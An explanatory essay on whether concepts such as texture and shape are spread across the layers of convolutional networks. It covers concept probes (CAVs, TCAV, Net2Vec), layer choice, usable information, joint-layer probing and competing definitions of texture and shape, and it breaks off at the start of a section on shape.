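# Whether concepts such as texture and shape are spread across the layers of a convolutional network

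## Layers, concepts and probes in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that classifies images by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for every class. Training adjusts the network's weights until photographs of zebras get high zebra scores. Because nobody programs in what a zebra looks like, researchers have to work out what the network learned.

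They often do this by looking for concepts, which are properties that a person can name and label in images, such as a colour, texture, part or object. A zebra, for example, can be told from other animals by its stripes and its roughly horse-like shape. Each of these properties might be represented in a single layer, in which case the question is which one, or spread across several. Most methods examine one layer at a time, which could be misleading if a concept is spread across layers.

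### From pixels to activation maps

Each layer consists of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three positions wide and three high, that slides over the layer's input. At every position, it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. In most networks, a rule called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, form a grid known as the filter's activation map, with high values wherever the input matched the filter's pattern. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps, or channels.

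A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence its activation, and it grows with depth. With filters three positions wide, a unit in the first layer depends on a patch 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second on 5 pixels, and a unit in the third on 7. Each layer adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the width, where k is the width of its filters and j is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in its input. The network also halves the resolution of its maps at a few points, usually by moving the filter two positions at a time. This doubles j, so the receptive field grows faster in later layers. Layers that work at the same resolution make up a stage.

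ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that turns up throughout this literature, has four stages. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and in the version that the TorchVision software library supplies, their last layers look like this:

| Stage | Grid of each map | Channels | Activations in total | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 35 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 91 pixels |
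| 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 | 267 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 | 427 pixels |

A patch 35 pixels wide can contain a few stripes but, in most photographs, not a whole zebra. By the end of stage 3, the receptive field is wider than the image. This is the obvious reason to expect textures in early layers and shapes in late ones, but it is weaker than it looks. The receptive field only limits what can influence a unit, and the unit may depend on much less. Also, although no single unit in stage 1 covers the zebra's outline, the units of that layer together do.

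ResNets also have skip connections. Each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, so information from an earlier block can pass through almost unchanged. Neighbouring layers within a stage therefore share much of their content. After stage 4, the network averages each map to a single number (global average pooling), and a final linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into one raw score, or logit, per class.

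### Finding a concept with a probe

These maps have no labels, so to connect them with "striped", an analyst needs example images and a probe, a small model that learns to predict the concept from the activations while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts "striped" if the result is positive. Analysts deliberately keep the probe simple because a powerful one could learn to detect stripes even from raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about the layer. Even a simple probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) repeat this warning in their survey of the field, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

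Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the linear probe into a direction. Their analyst collects positive images (striped things) and negative ones (random photographs), runs both sets through the network and stops at a chosen layer *l*. Each image is now a long list of activations, because the method flattens the layer's maps into one vector with width × height × channels entries. A linear classifier then looks for a plane with the positive examples on one side and the negative ones on the other:

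v · a + b > 0 for striped images, v · a + b ≤ 0 for the rest,

where *a* is the vector of activations. The vector *v* stands at right angles to the plane and points towards the striped side. It is the concept activation vector, or CAV. There are other recipes; the simplest subtracts the average activations of the negative images from those of the positive ones.

At the end of ResNet-50's stage 4, *v* has 100,352 entries, and the analyst may have only a hundred images to fit them with. With so many more weights than examples, some plane will almost always separate the training images, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random collection of pictures yields a CAV. The relevant measure is therefore accuracy on images not used in the fitting. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute CAVs, follows the usual interpretation that low accuracy on these images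 means the network has not sufficiently learned the concept by that layer.

### The TCAV score

High accuracy shows that a layer encodes stripes, but not that the network uses them to classify something as a zebra. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, measure that use separately with the TCAV score, short for "testing with CAVs".

Suppose h is the rest of the network, from layer *l* up to the zebra logit. For one zebra photograph the analyst asks how the logit would change if the activations moved a tiny step along *v*:

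S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how strongly the logit reacts to each activation, and its product with *v* gives the reaction to the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, v is (0.8, 0.6), and four zebra photographs have gradients (0.5, −0.2), (0.1, −0.5), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.39). The sensitivities are 0.28, −0.22, 0.30 and 0.006. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75.

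The fourth photograph counts as much as the third, although its sensitivity is fifty times smaller and a slightly different *v* would have made it negative. Schnoor and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw. Using more example images makes the CAV more stable, but when the true influence is close to zero, whether an image counts as positive is still random. The researchers replace this all-or-nothing count with a gradual one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half.

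A tutorial for Captum, a software library for inspecting neural networks, applies the method to 50 zebra photographs and three neighbouring layers of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. It averages gradients along a path from a baseline image instead of taking the plain gradient. With one set of random images as the negatives, "striped" scores 1.00 in all three layers. With another set, it scores 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98, where 0.98 means 49 of the 50 photographs. The average sensitivity in the middle layer drops from 2.20 to 1.08 between the two sets, although the score there is 1.00 both times.

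Since random images also yield CAVs, a high score alone proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting with many different sets of negatives, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In their own experiments, "dotted" got a high score for zebras in one GoogLeNet layer but failed this test.

### Net2Vec and the region of a concept

A CAV applies to the whole image. The probe in *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) is also meant to mark where in the image the concept is. It works in five steps on the activation maps of one layer.

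1. For each filter, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed over all images and positions, and turn its map into ones (above) and zeros (below).
2. Multiply each of these maps by a learned weight, one weight per filter, and add them up.
3. Pass the sum at each position through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the hand-drawn mask that outlines the concept.
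5. Count every position above one half as part of the predicted region.

Training adjusts the weights until the predicted regions match the hand-drawn ones as closely as possible. The list of weights then represents the concept in that layer, much as a CAV does. However, a Net2Vec weight applies to a filter at every position, while a CAV has a separate weight for each position of each map. A CAV can therefore come to mean "stripes on the left of the picture" if the stripes in the example images are mostly on the left. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built such vectors deliberately in *Explaining Explainability*.

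Fong and Vedaldi score the predicted region by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true region divided by the total area the two cover. If the prediction covers 60 pixels, the true region 40, and the overlap is 25, the IoU is 25 / (60 + 40 − 25) = 0.33. For their main score, they add up the intersections over all images with the concept and divide by the sum of the unions, so large objects count more than small ones. Network Dissection, an earlier method, matched single filters to concepts, which amounts to setting all weights but one to zero. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts. So concepts tend to be spread over the filters *within* a layer, but this result doesn't show whether they are also spread across layers.

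The images come from Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts. Broden labels textures only for the image as a whole, so there is no outline of "striped" regions to compare a prediction with. For textures, Fong and Vedaldi therefore had to use a variant that averages each map over all positions and predicts only whether the concept occurs somewhere in the image.

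The other limit is resolution. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid stands for a square 32 pixels wide, so even a perfect probe would produce a blocky mask. Fong and Vedaldi saw this when they compared architectures. GoogLeNet's last layer, at 7 × 7, scored below VGG16's last layer, at 14 × 14, while an earlier GoogLeNet layer, also at 14 × 14, scored above it. A late layer can therefore have a low IoU because its grid is coarse, even when it isn't missing information about the object.

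### How analysts choose a layer

With each of these tools, the analyst has to pick a layer before getting a number. A CAV from the end of ResNet-50's stage 3 has 200,704 entries and one from the end of stage 4 has 100,352, so they can't be added or compared directly. The TCAV score depends on the layer both through *v* and through the point where the analyst cuts the network to take the gradient. Net2Vec has one weight for each filter of one layer. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) lists among TCAV's main weaknesses that it computes its vectors separately for each layer and leaves it unclear which layer to rely on.

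The most principled rule is to choose the layer where the probe is most accurate. Kim and colleagues plotted probe accuracy layer by layer as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept. Nicolson and colleagues required 90% accuracy and dropped an early layer of their small six-layer network that fell short for shapes and textures. But accuracy often differs too little between layers to justify a choice. In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues' probes for "striped" scored above 96% in every layer they tested.

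In many of the remaining cases, researchers choose the layer by habit. Lee and colleagues use the final convolutional layer to explain CAVs in their survey without saying why, and the Captum tutorial gives no reason for its three layers. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images, describes a trade-off in which earlier layers are better for judging the similarity of textures and colours, and later ones for objects. It reports that "mixed_8", a late layer of the Inception-V3 network, gave the best compromise. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a similar trade-off for heatmaps of concepts. The maps are finer in earlier layers, but "car" is hard to make out there.

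If textures are easier to find in one layer and objects in another, a single layer chosen as a compromise will be second best for at least one of them. The choice of layer may also not carry over to other networks. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) compared how much concept activation vectors (CAVs) vary from one fitting to the next, and the layer where they varied least was at a different relative depth in each architecture.

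Direct tests of the choice of layer are less common. *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based heatmaps, reports results for the last three layers of a convolutional network. The final layer scored best on all four quality measures, but only by small margins. On one measure, the three layers scored 50.4, 50.8 and 51.1. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the middle layer did best (35.4, against 34.9 for the first and 32.4 for the last). *ConEx* concludes that the choice of layer matters more in transformers, but the transformer layers it tested span the whole depth of the model, while the convolutional layers are adjacent. The result is good evidence that the last few layers of a convolutional network are interchangeable for this purpose, but it provides no evidence about the early layers.

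### The argument for one late layer

There is still a serious case for using only one layer near the output, partly because it takes less computation. For one of their ImageNet tests, Nicolson and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs for each of 16 concepts in each of 8 layers. That makes 3,840 classifiers, where a single layer would have needed 480, and they considered it infeasible to cover all the layers of a ResNet-50. Using one layer also gives one answer per concept, so nobody has to explain why two layers disagree.

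The better argument for probing late layers is that an ordinary convolutional network has no route around them. If stripes influence the zebra score, that influence has to pass through stage 4. Early layers also carry plenty of detail that the network later discards, so a probe can find a concept there that has no effect on the output. Nicolson and colleagues give this reason for working near the end of the network, and add that late layers can represent richer concepts.

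Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, take the argument furthest. After the last convolutional layer of a ResNet only averaging and a linear layer remain, so for a class with final-layer weights W the logit is

logit = average(A) · W + b,

where A stands for the layer's activation maps. The method looks for a small set of directions P such that the activations at every position are roughly a sum of these directions with non-negative amounts S, or A ≈ SP. Putting this into the formula gives average(S) · PW + b, up to the error of the approximation. Each concept's weight is its entry in PW. It is an exact number and the same for every image, while in any earlier layer the weight varies from image to image and the analyst has to settle for an average.

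They also checked how much the short list of concepts leaves out. When 30 or more directions replaced the original 2,048 channels, accuracy fell by only 2 to 5%. The test was fairly easy, since each set of directions came from images of a single class and only the top five classes counted as candidates. Even so, the small drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that a late layer holds only a fragment of what the network needs.

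The same linearity breaks the TCAV score. If the gradient is identical for every image, so is the sensitivity, and the share of images with positive sensitivity can only be 0 or 1. An analyst can get around this defect in the score by reporting the weight itself. To avoid the problem, Nicolson and colleagues skip the final layer and start just before it. They also advise making CAVs in several layers, because TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other.

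The argument itself has a gap that is harder to get around. Whatever affects the decision must pass through the last layer, but it may have changed form by then. By stage 4, the network may have merged stripes, mane and outline into general evidence for "zebra". A probe for "striped" at that stage could then fail, or succeed only because striped things are so often zebras, even if a separate representation of stripes at stage 1 contributed much to the decision.

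## What it means for a concept to be spread across layers

If a probe for "striped" fails at stage 4, the network may have discarded information about stripes by then, or kept it in a form the probe can't detect. Saying that stage 4 doesn't "encode" stripes doesn't distinguish these cases or establish whether the network ever used the information. The same ambiguity affects the claim in *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) that texture and shape are spread across layers, which the paper gives as a reason for building concept vectors from several layers at once.

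### Present, readable and used

A concept is *present* in a layer if the layer's activations determine it, however much computation it takes to extract it. It is *readable* if a specified simple probe, such as a linear one, can extract it. It is *used* if changing it in that layer changes the network's output. All three come in degrees, since the activations can determine the concept for some images and leave it uncertain for others.

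A layer can contain information about a concept in a form that is hard to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) shows the raw bytes of an image file next to the picture they produce, which is of a lion. The bytes contain all the information in the picture, but a person reading them could not quickly recognize the lion.

If a concept counts as present in any layer that carries information about it, then in some networks it is present in every layer. Mutual information measures this as the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces the average uncertainty about another. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in networks with no randomness and a strictly increasing nonlinearity, such as the sigmoid, the mutual information between the input and any layer is either infinite or a constant that doesn't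 depend on the weights. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. Most convolutional classifiers use the ordinary ReLU, so they can lose information, but they don't have to lose much.

Readability depends on the probe, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition of information. Let V be the set of probes that the analyst allows, A the activations and C the concept. The usable information is

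I_V(A → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | A).

Here H_V(C | A) is the lowest average surprise that any probe in V can achieve when given A, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer. H_V(C) is the same quantity for probes that get no input and can only use how common the concept is. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

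When V is limited, computation can create usable information. In Xu and colleagues' encryption example, a coded message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, but someone without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a network layer can make information usable by a linear probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a representation contains much information about a label, but little of it is linearly usable because the label is encoded nonlinearly.

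Whether a concept can be decoded from a layer and whether the network uses it there are separate questions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from the parts of the representation that belong to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

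Convolutional networks can also represent concepts that they don't use. The last layer of ResNet-50 computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 averages, so the averages can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. A concept that lies along one of these directions may be readable from the averages, but it has no effect on the scores.

### How much late layers keep

Many researchers believed that convolutional networks classify well because they progressively discard irrelevant detail. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a network that can't discard anything before its final averaging step. Each block splits its input into two halves, x and y. It passes y on unchanged and replaces x with x + F(y), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. Because y is unchanged, one can compute F(y) again and subtract it to recover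 x, even if F isn't invertible. To reduce the resolution, the network moves positions into extra channels instead of dropping them as other networks do.

Jacobsen and colleagues could recover ImageNet photographs from the last convolutional layer of their network with a relative error of 0.000003. One version of the network misclassified 24.7% of images, the same as a ResNet-50, but it had 181 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters misclassified 26.7%. A network can therefore classify well without losing information, though this doesn't prove that ordinary networks keep everything.

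Some details of an image remain much more prominent than others in the last layer. For a typical photograph, 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 independent ways to change the pixels accounted for 97% of the layer's response, measured as a sum of squares. The layer still retains the rest of the image, but mostly as very faint differences.

Although this network discards no information, linear classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes improved steadily with depth. Alain and Bengio found the same in an ordinary ResNet-50, where the error of linear probes for the 1,000 classes fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Both studies averaged each feature map over all positions before fitting, so the later probes had more inputs because later layers have more channels. That can't fully explain the improvement, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% within ResNet-50's stage 3, where every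 block has 1,024 channels.

In ordinary networks, researchers have tested what information is present in a layer by trying to reconstruct the image from that layer's activations. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) reports that all the convolutional layers of an ImageNet classifier keep a photographically faithful version of the image, though it gets fuzzier in deeper layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the image from AlexNet's activations. This second network could recover colours and the rough positions of objects even from the 1,000 final class scores.

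In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a modern image generator to reconstruct photographs from ResNet-50's last 7 × 7 maps. They ran 10,000 reconstructions back through the classifier. In 87% of cases, its top class for the original photograph was among its top five for the reconstruction. When the generator received only the average of each map, this fell to 47%. The reconstructions from the full maps had the right layout, but they matched colours and textures much less exactly than reconstructions from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. This fits the idea that ResNet-50's last stage preserves layout better than colour and texture, and suggests that the balance differs between architectures.

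Reconstructions are easy to overinterpret because the decoder has learned what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed colour images from hand-designed descriptors of greyscale pictures, and their network often coloured grass and sky correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour. A convincing texture in a reconstruction may also come from the decoder. Their test with a red apple is more informative. They recoloured the apple green and blue and could still recover the colour from the final class scores, although general knowledge about apples would not have produced a blue one.

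A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a better decoder might have succeeded. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) therefore treat their results in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* as lower bounds. In nine ImageNet networks, they measured how much of each layer's own input a linear decoder can recover from that layer's output, one small patch at a time. In seven of the networks, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer with filters wider than one position to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer.

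The number of independent directions in which the patches varied, relative to the number of output channels, predicted this loss more consistently than depth did. Preservation ranged from 38% to 85% across four ResNet-50 layers with identical dimensions, and was highest in the layer with the least compression. Training often made little difference or increased the loss. In 10 of 13 models, the trained filters preserved less on average than random ones. In a ResNet, however, the skip connection carries the block's input around these convolutions, so a lossy convolution doesn't make the whole block lossy.

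### Four patterns over depth

If concepts usually remain present to some degree, the more useful question is how their readability changes from layer to layer. There are four simple patterns. To tell them apart, an analyst needs probes on single layers, a joint probe that sees several layers at once, and the difference between them:

joint gain = score of the joint probe − score of the best single-layer probe of equal capacity.

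| Pattern | What happens with depth | Single-layer probes | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same information stays readable | Similar scores, with errors on the same images | No gain |
| Refined | The concept becomes easier to read | Scores rise | Better than the early layer, no better than the late one |
| Divided | Different layers make different components readable | No layer reaches the full score | Better than every single layer |
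| Local | Only one layer makes the concept readable | One clear peak | No better than the peak |

A concept that is kept from layer to layer is "spread across layers" in the sense that it can be found in many of them, and any one is enough. Only a concept that is divided among layers requires several at once. Finding stripes at every depth therefore does not show that single-layer analysis is missing something.

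Single-layer scores are often not enough to tell which pattern applies. Suppose probes on two layers are each right for 85% of images. If both fail on the same 15%, the second layer adds nothing, but if they fail on different images, a joint probe might classify almost every image correctly. Where every layer already scores above 96%, as with "striped" in ResNet-50, a joint probe can gain less than four points.

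Real results will be less tidy than the table. With few training images, a joint probe may do slightly better on a kept concept by averaging out noise, or slightly worse because it has more weights to fit. The patterns can also mix, for example if the network keeps stripes while refining the outline.

### What a second layer can add

In an ordinary chain of layers, a later layer cannot hold information that an earlier one lacks, so a joint gain does not show that each layer holds information missing from the other.

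1. The network is frozen and has no randomness, so the same activations in the early layer always produce the same activations in the later one.
2. Nothing about the image reaches the later layer except through the early one.
3. The probe sees the early layer complete, just as the network passes it on.

Call the two layers' activations A1 and A2. Under these premises A2 is a function of A1, so anyone who has A1 could compute A2 without looking at the image again. Once A1 is known, A2 therefore provides no further information about the concept C:

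I(C; A1, A2) = I(C; A1) + I(C; A2 | A1) = I(C; A1) + 0.

One can also split the same total the other way round:

I(C; A1, A2) = I(C; A2) + I(C; A1 | A2) ≥ I(C; A2).

The last term is the information the early layer adds about the concept once the later layer is known. It can't be negative, so the early layer holds at least as much information about the concept as the later one, a result called the data-processing inequality. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) applies this to a whole network: information about the correct label can only stay the same or fall from each layer to the next. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (2018) estimated information about the input in small convolutional networks and found that, in most cases, it did not increase from one layer to the next, as the inequality requires.

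A joint gain over the early layer must therefore come from the later layer making information that was already in the early layer more readable. A joint gain over the later layer doesn't by itself show whether the early layer supplies information that the network has since lost or information that the later layer still holds in a less readable form.

### A worked example

Let t, u and v be three independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Let s = u XOR v, which is 1 if exactly one of u and v is 1, and let the concept be c = t AND s. For example, t could mean "has stripes", and u and v could be two local cues that reveal a horse's outline only in combination, so that c means "striped and horse-shaped". The early layer holds (t, u, v), and the later layer holds only s. A network can compute s with two ReLU units, since s = ReLU(u + v) − 2 × ReLU(u + v − 1).

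The concept is true in two of the eight equally likely cases, (t, u, v) = (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). A linear probe on the early layer can identify one of them with the rule t + u − v > 1.5, which is right in seven of the eight cases. It can't be right in all eight, because when t is 1 it would have to give high scores to (u, v) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) and low scores to (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any weighted sum, the scores of the first pair add up to the same total as the scores of the second pair.

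When s is 0, the later layer is enough to determine the answer. When s is 1, the answer also depends on t, which the later layer no longer contains. No probe on that layer can therefore do better than 75%, which is the same accuracy as always answering "no". With both layers, the rule t + s > 1.5 is always right.

| Probe input | Information about c | Best linear accuracy | Linearly usable information |
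|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer (t, u, v) | 0.81 bits | 87.5% | 0.31 bits |
| Later layer (s) | 0.31 bits | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Both layers | 0.81 bits | 100% | 0.81 bits |

The joint gain is 12.5 percentage points, although the two layers together contain no more information than the early layer alone. A nonlinear probe with a single ReLU unit confirms this by scoring 100% on the early layer. It tests whether t + u + v − 2 × ReLU(u + v − 1) exceeds 1.5. The concept is therefore divided between the layers for linear probes but local to the early layer for nonlinear probes, which can't recover it from the later layer alone. A claim that a concept is spread across layers is ambiguous unless it specifies the probe.

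The comparison also depends on the score. The early layer is well ahead of the later one in accuracy, but the two tie in linearly usable information. This measure penalises confident mistakes, and the rule that is right in seven cases is confidently wrong in the eighth. The best linear probe by this measure ignores u and v and uses only t.

The example also shows that a probe can read a concept from a network that doesn't use it. Everything after the later layer depends only on s, so this network can never respond to c itself. The joint probe succeeds by combining s with a component that the network has already dropped. A joint gain can therefore occur even if the network never combines the two components.

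### Where the premises fail

If a skip connection carried t forward in the example, the later layer would hold (t, s), and a linear probe on that layer alone would score 100%. The concept would then be refined instead of divided. Skip connections can therefore make joint probes less necessary by collecting old and new information in one layer.

Skip connections break the data-processing argument only if the analyst probes a layer that they bypass. In a ResNet, a block with input x produces ReLU(x + F(x)), which depends only on x, so the argument's premise holds between the outputs of whole blocks. A layer inside F doesn't determine the block's output, because x also reaches the output through the skip connection.

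Longer connections cause more trouble. A U-Net, a convolutional network for outlining objects in medical images, sends the output of early layers directly to late ones. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, estimated how much each of the 23 layers in such a network reveals about the input. Early in training, the estimate rose again at layers 11, 14, 17 and 20, where the connections rejoin. Parallel branches, as in GoogLeNet, have a similar effect because what follows depends on the combined output of all the branches.

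Analysts break the third premise most easily. Alain and Bengio's averaging reduces the output of ResNet-50's stage 1 from 802,816 activations to 256. This removes the positions of edges and patches, which later layers need to assemble an outline. If a later layer then improves on the averaged early one, it may be supplying information that the averaging removed but the network kept.

A Net2Vec probe has the same problem, because it thresholds the activations and judges each position separately. A later unit at the same position combines information from neighbouring positions in the early layer, which the early probe never does. Probing both layers together can therefore mark an object's region more accurately because the later layer covers more of the surroundings.

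### Whether the probe learned the concept itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used a language model to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. The network can't have learned the random labels, so a probe can only succeed on the control task by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

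This makes it risky to test a joint gain just by giving the early layer a more powerful probe. If that probe matches the joint one, the early layer did contain the concept, but the probe may have computed the concept itself from simpler information in that layer. Comparing real accuracy with control accuracy can also change the ranking of layers. Probe accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the language model's first layer than on its second, but the gap between real and control accuracy was 5.4 points larger on the second.

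Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well an image probe can perform by relying on things that merely accompany a concept. They trained ordinary linear probes for 148 objects on a late layer of ResNet-50. For each object, they then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and used those as the positive examples for a second probe. The second horse probe, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. On average, the second probes still recognised the original concepts with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A joint probe has more of these accompanying features available to it. It could combine an outline from one layer with the grass behind the horse from another, and score better without detecting more of the concept.

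"Equal capacity" in the definition of joint gain is meant to limit these effects, but it is hard to achieve. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer the closest formal counterpart. With B as the baseline layer and A as the layer under study, they compute

score on [B, A] − score on [B, 0],

where the zeros take the place of A, so that both probes have the same number of inputs. The result is the usable information that A adds to B. In two language models, this changed the picture over depth. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in later layers, but much of the decline disappeared once the researchers discounted what the input layer already made readable.

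Conditional probing measures improvement over a chosen baseline, while joint gain measures improvement over the best single layer. In the worked example, the later layer adds 12.5 points to the early one, and the early layer adds 25 points to the later one. The joint gain is 12.5 points because the early layer scores higher on its own.

Padding with zeros equalises the number of inputs but not the probe's capacity, because weights on zeros have no effect. If A is a nonlinear function of B, a linear probe on both is in effect a nonlinear probe on B, with the network's own layers as its hidden units. Even untrained layers can help the probe in this way. In a small digit-recognition network with random weights, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU.

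A stricter comparison would replace the trained later layer with an untrained layer of the same size that takes the same early activations as input. If using both layers together still gives the same gain, the gain comes from the extra nonlinearity, not from anything the network learned about the concept.

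## What counts as texture and what counts as shape

A probe learns from labelled images, so the layer where it finds texture or shape depends partly on the definitions used to label the images. Some definitions of texture apply to a patch a few pixels wide, while some definitions of shape apply only to a whole object. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about depth just because they defined the terms differently.

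### Texture as a set of statistics

A texture looks much the same wherever you crop it. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a formula. They run an image through VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier with 16 convolutional layers. For every pair of filters in a layer, they then measure how strongly the two respond in the same places:

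G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk

The entry for filters i and j in a layer's Gram matrix is the sum of F_ik F_jk over all positions k, where F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k. Because each sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

In an invented example, a layer has four positions, and its filters for vertical edges and dark patches both have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2, and rearranging both maps in the same way doesn't change it. If the dark patches were at the other two positions, (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry would be 0, although each map's average would be the same.

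Gatys and colleagues test what these numbers capture by starting from white noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of the original image. Matching only the first layer produces an image with little more structure than noise, while matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produces one almost indistinguishable from the original texture. When the original is a photograph of an object, the result is scrambled, but pieces of it remain intact, and these pieces get larger as more layers are matched.

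Texture in this sense is spread across layers by definition, since the description is a list of Gram matrices from several layers. The definition is little evidence of how the network stores texture. Much of the list is redundant, since using only five layers, one for each resolution, cut it from about 852,000 numbers to 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) produced good textures from a single layer of untrained filters. However, Gatys and colleagues got no usable textures from VGG-19 with random weights, so whether training matters depends on the architecture.

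Gram matrices from late layers also contain more than most people would call texture. By the formula for receptive fields, a unit in VGG-19's fourth pooling layer covers a square 124 pixels wide, and one in the fifth covers a square 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. A unit that covers the whole image can respond to a whole dog, and discarding the unit's position doesn't remove the dog's shape. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of the fifth pooling layer, and the correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of ImageNet images, against 88.6% for the full network. This doesn't show that texture is nearly enough to recognise objects, because the classifier could have used shape too.

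Regular patterns cause the opposite problem. Gatys and colleagues report failures on brick walls, and *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) found that Gram matrices missed long-range structure that another kind of correlation matrix reproduced. Researchers still use the Gram definition. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare networks.

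### Texture as a label or a style

The texture labels in Broden, the image collection Net2Vec uses, come from the Describable Textures Dataset. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced this dataset, which labels 5,640 images using a set of 47 English adjectives such as "striped". *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015) stresses that the labels are subjective and don't correspond to materials. For example, both a leaf and a slab of marble can be "veined".

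Under this definition, a texture is the set of patterns that people describe with the same word. "Striped" covers wide and narrow stripes, straight and curved ones, and any pair of colours. An early layer may make one kind of stripe easy to read without doing so for the whole category. A probe for "striped" could therefore perform best at a later layer than a probe for a specific pattern.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a third definition when they built Stylized ImageNet: texture is whatever a style-transfer program replaces. They used the program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which roughly preserves the large outlines but replaces the local patterns and colours. Because the style is unrelated to the class, a network trained on these images can't use it to tell a cat from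 a car.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal ImageNet images but only 16.4% of stylized ones. When trained on stylized images, the same architecture reached 79.0% on stylized images and 82.6% on normal ones. Features learned without reliable texture thus transferred to normal images much better than features learned from normal images transferred to stylized ones.

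### Three meanings of shape

"Shape" can refer to a local contour, such as the curve of a zebra's ear. It can also refer to the silhouette, meaning the region the zebra covers, or to the arrangement of parts, such as four legs below a body with a neck and head at one end.

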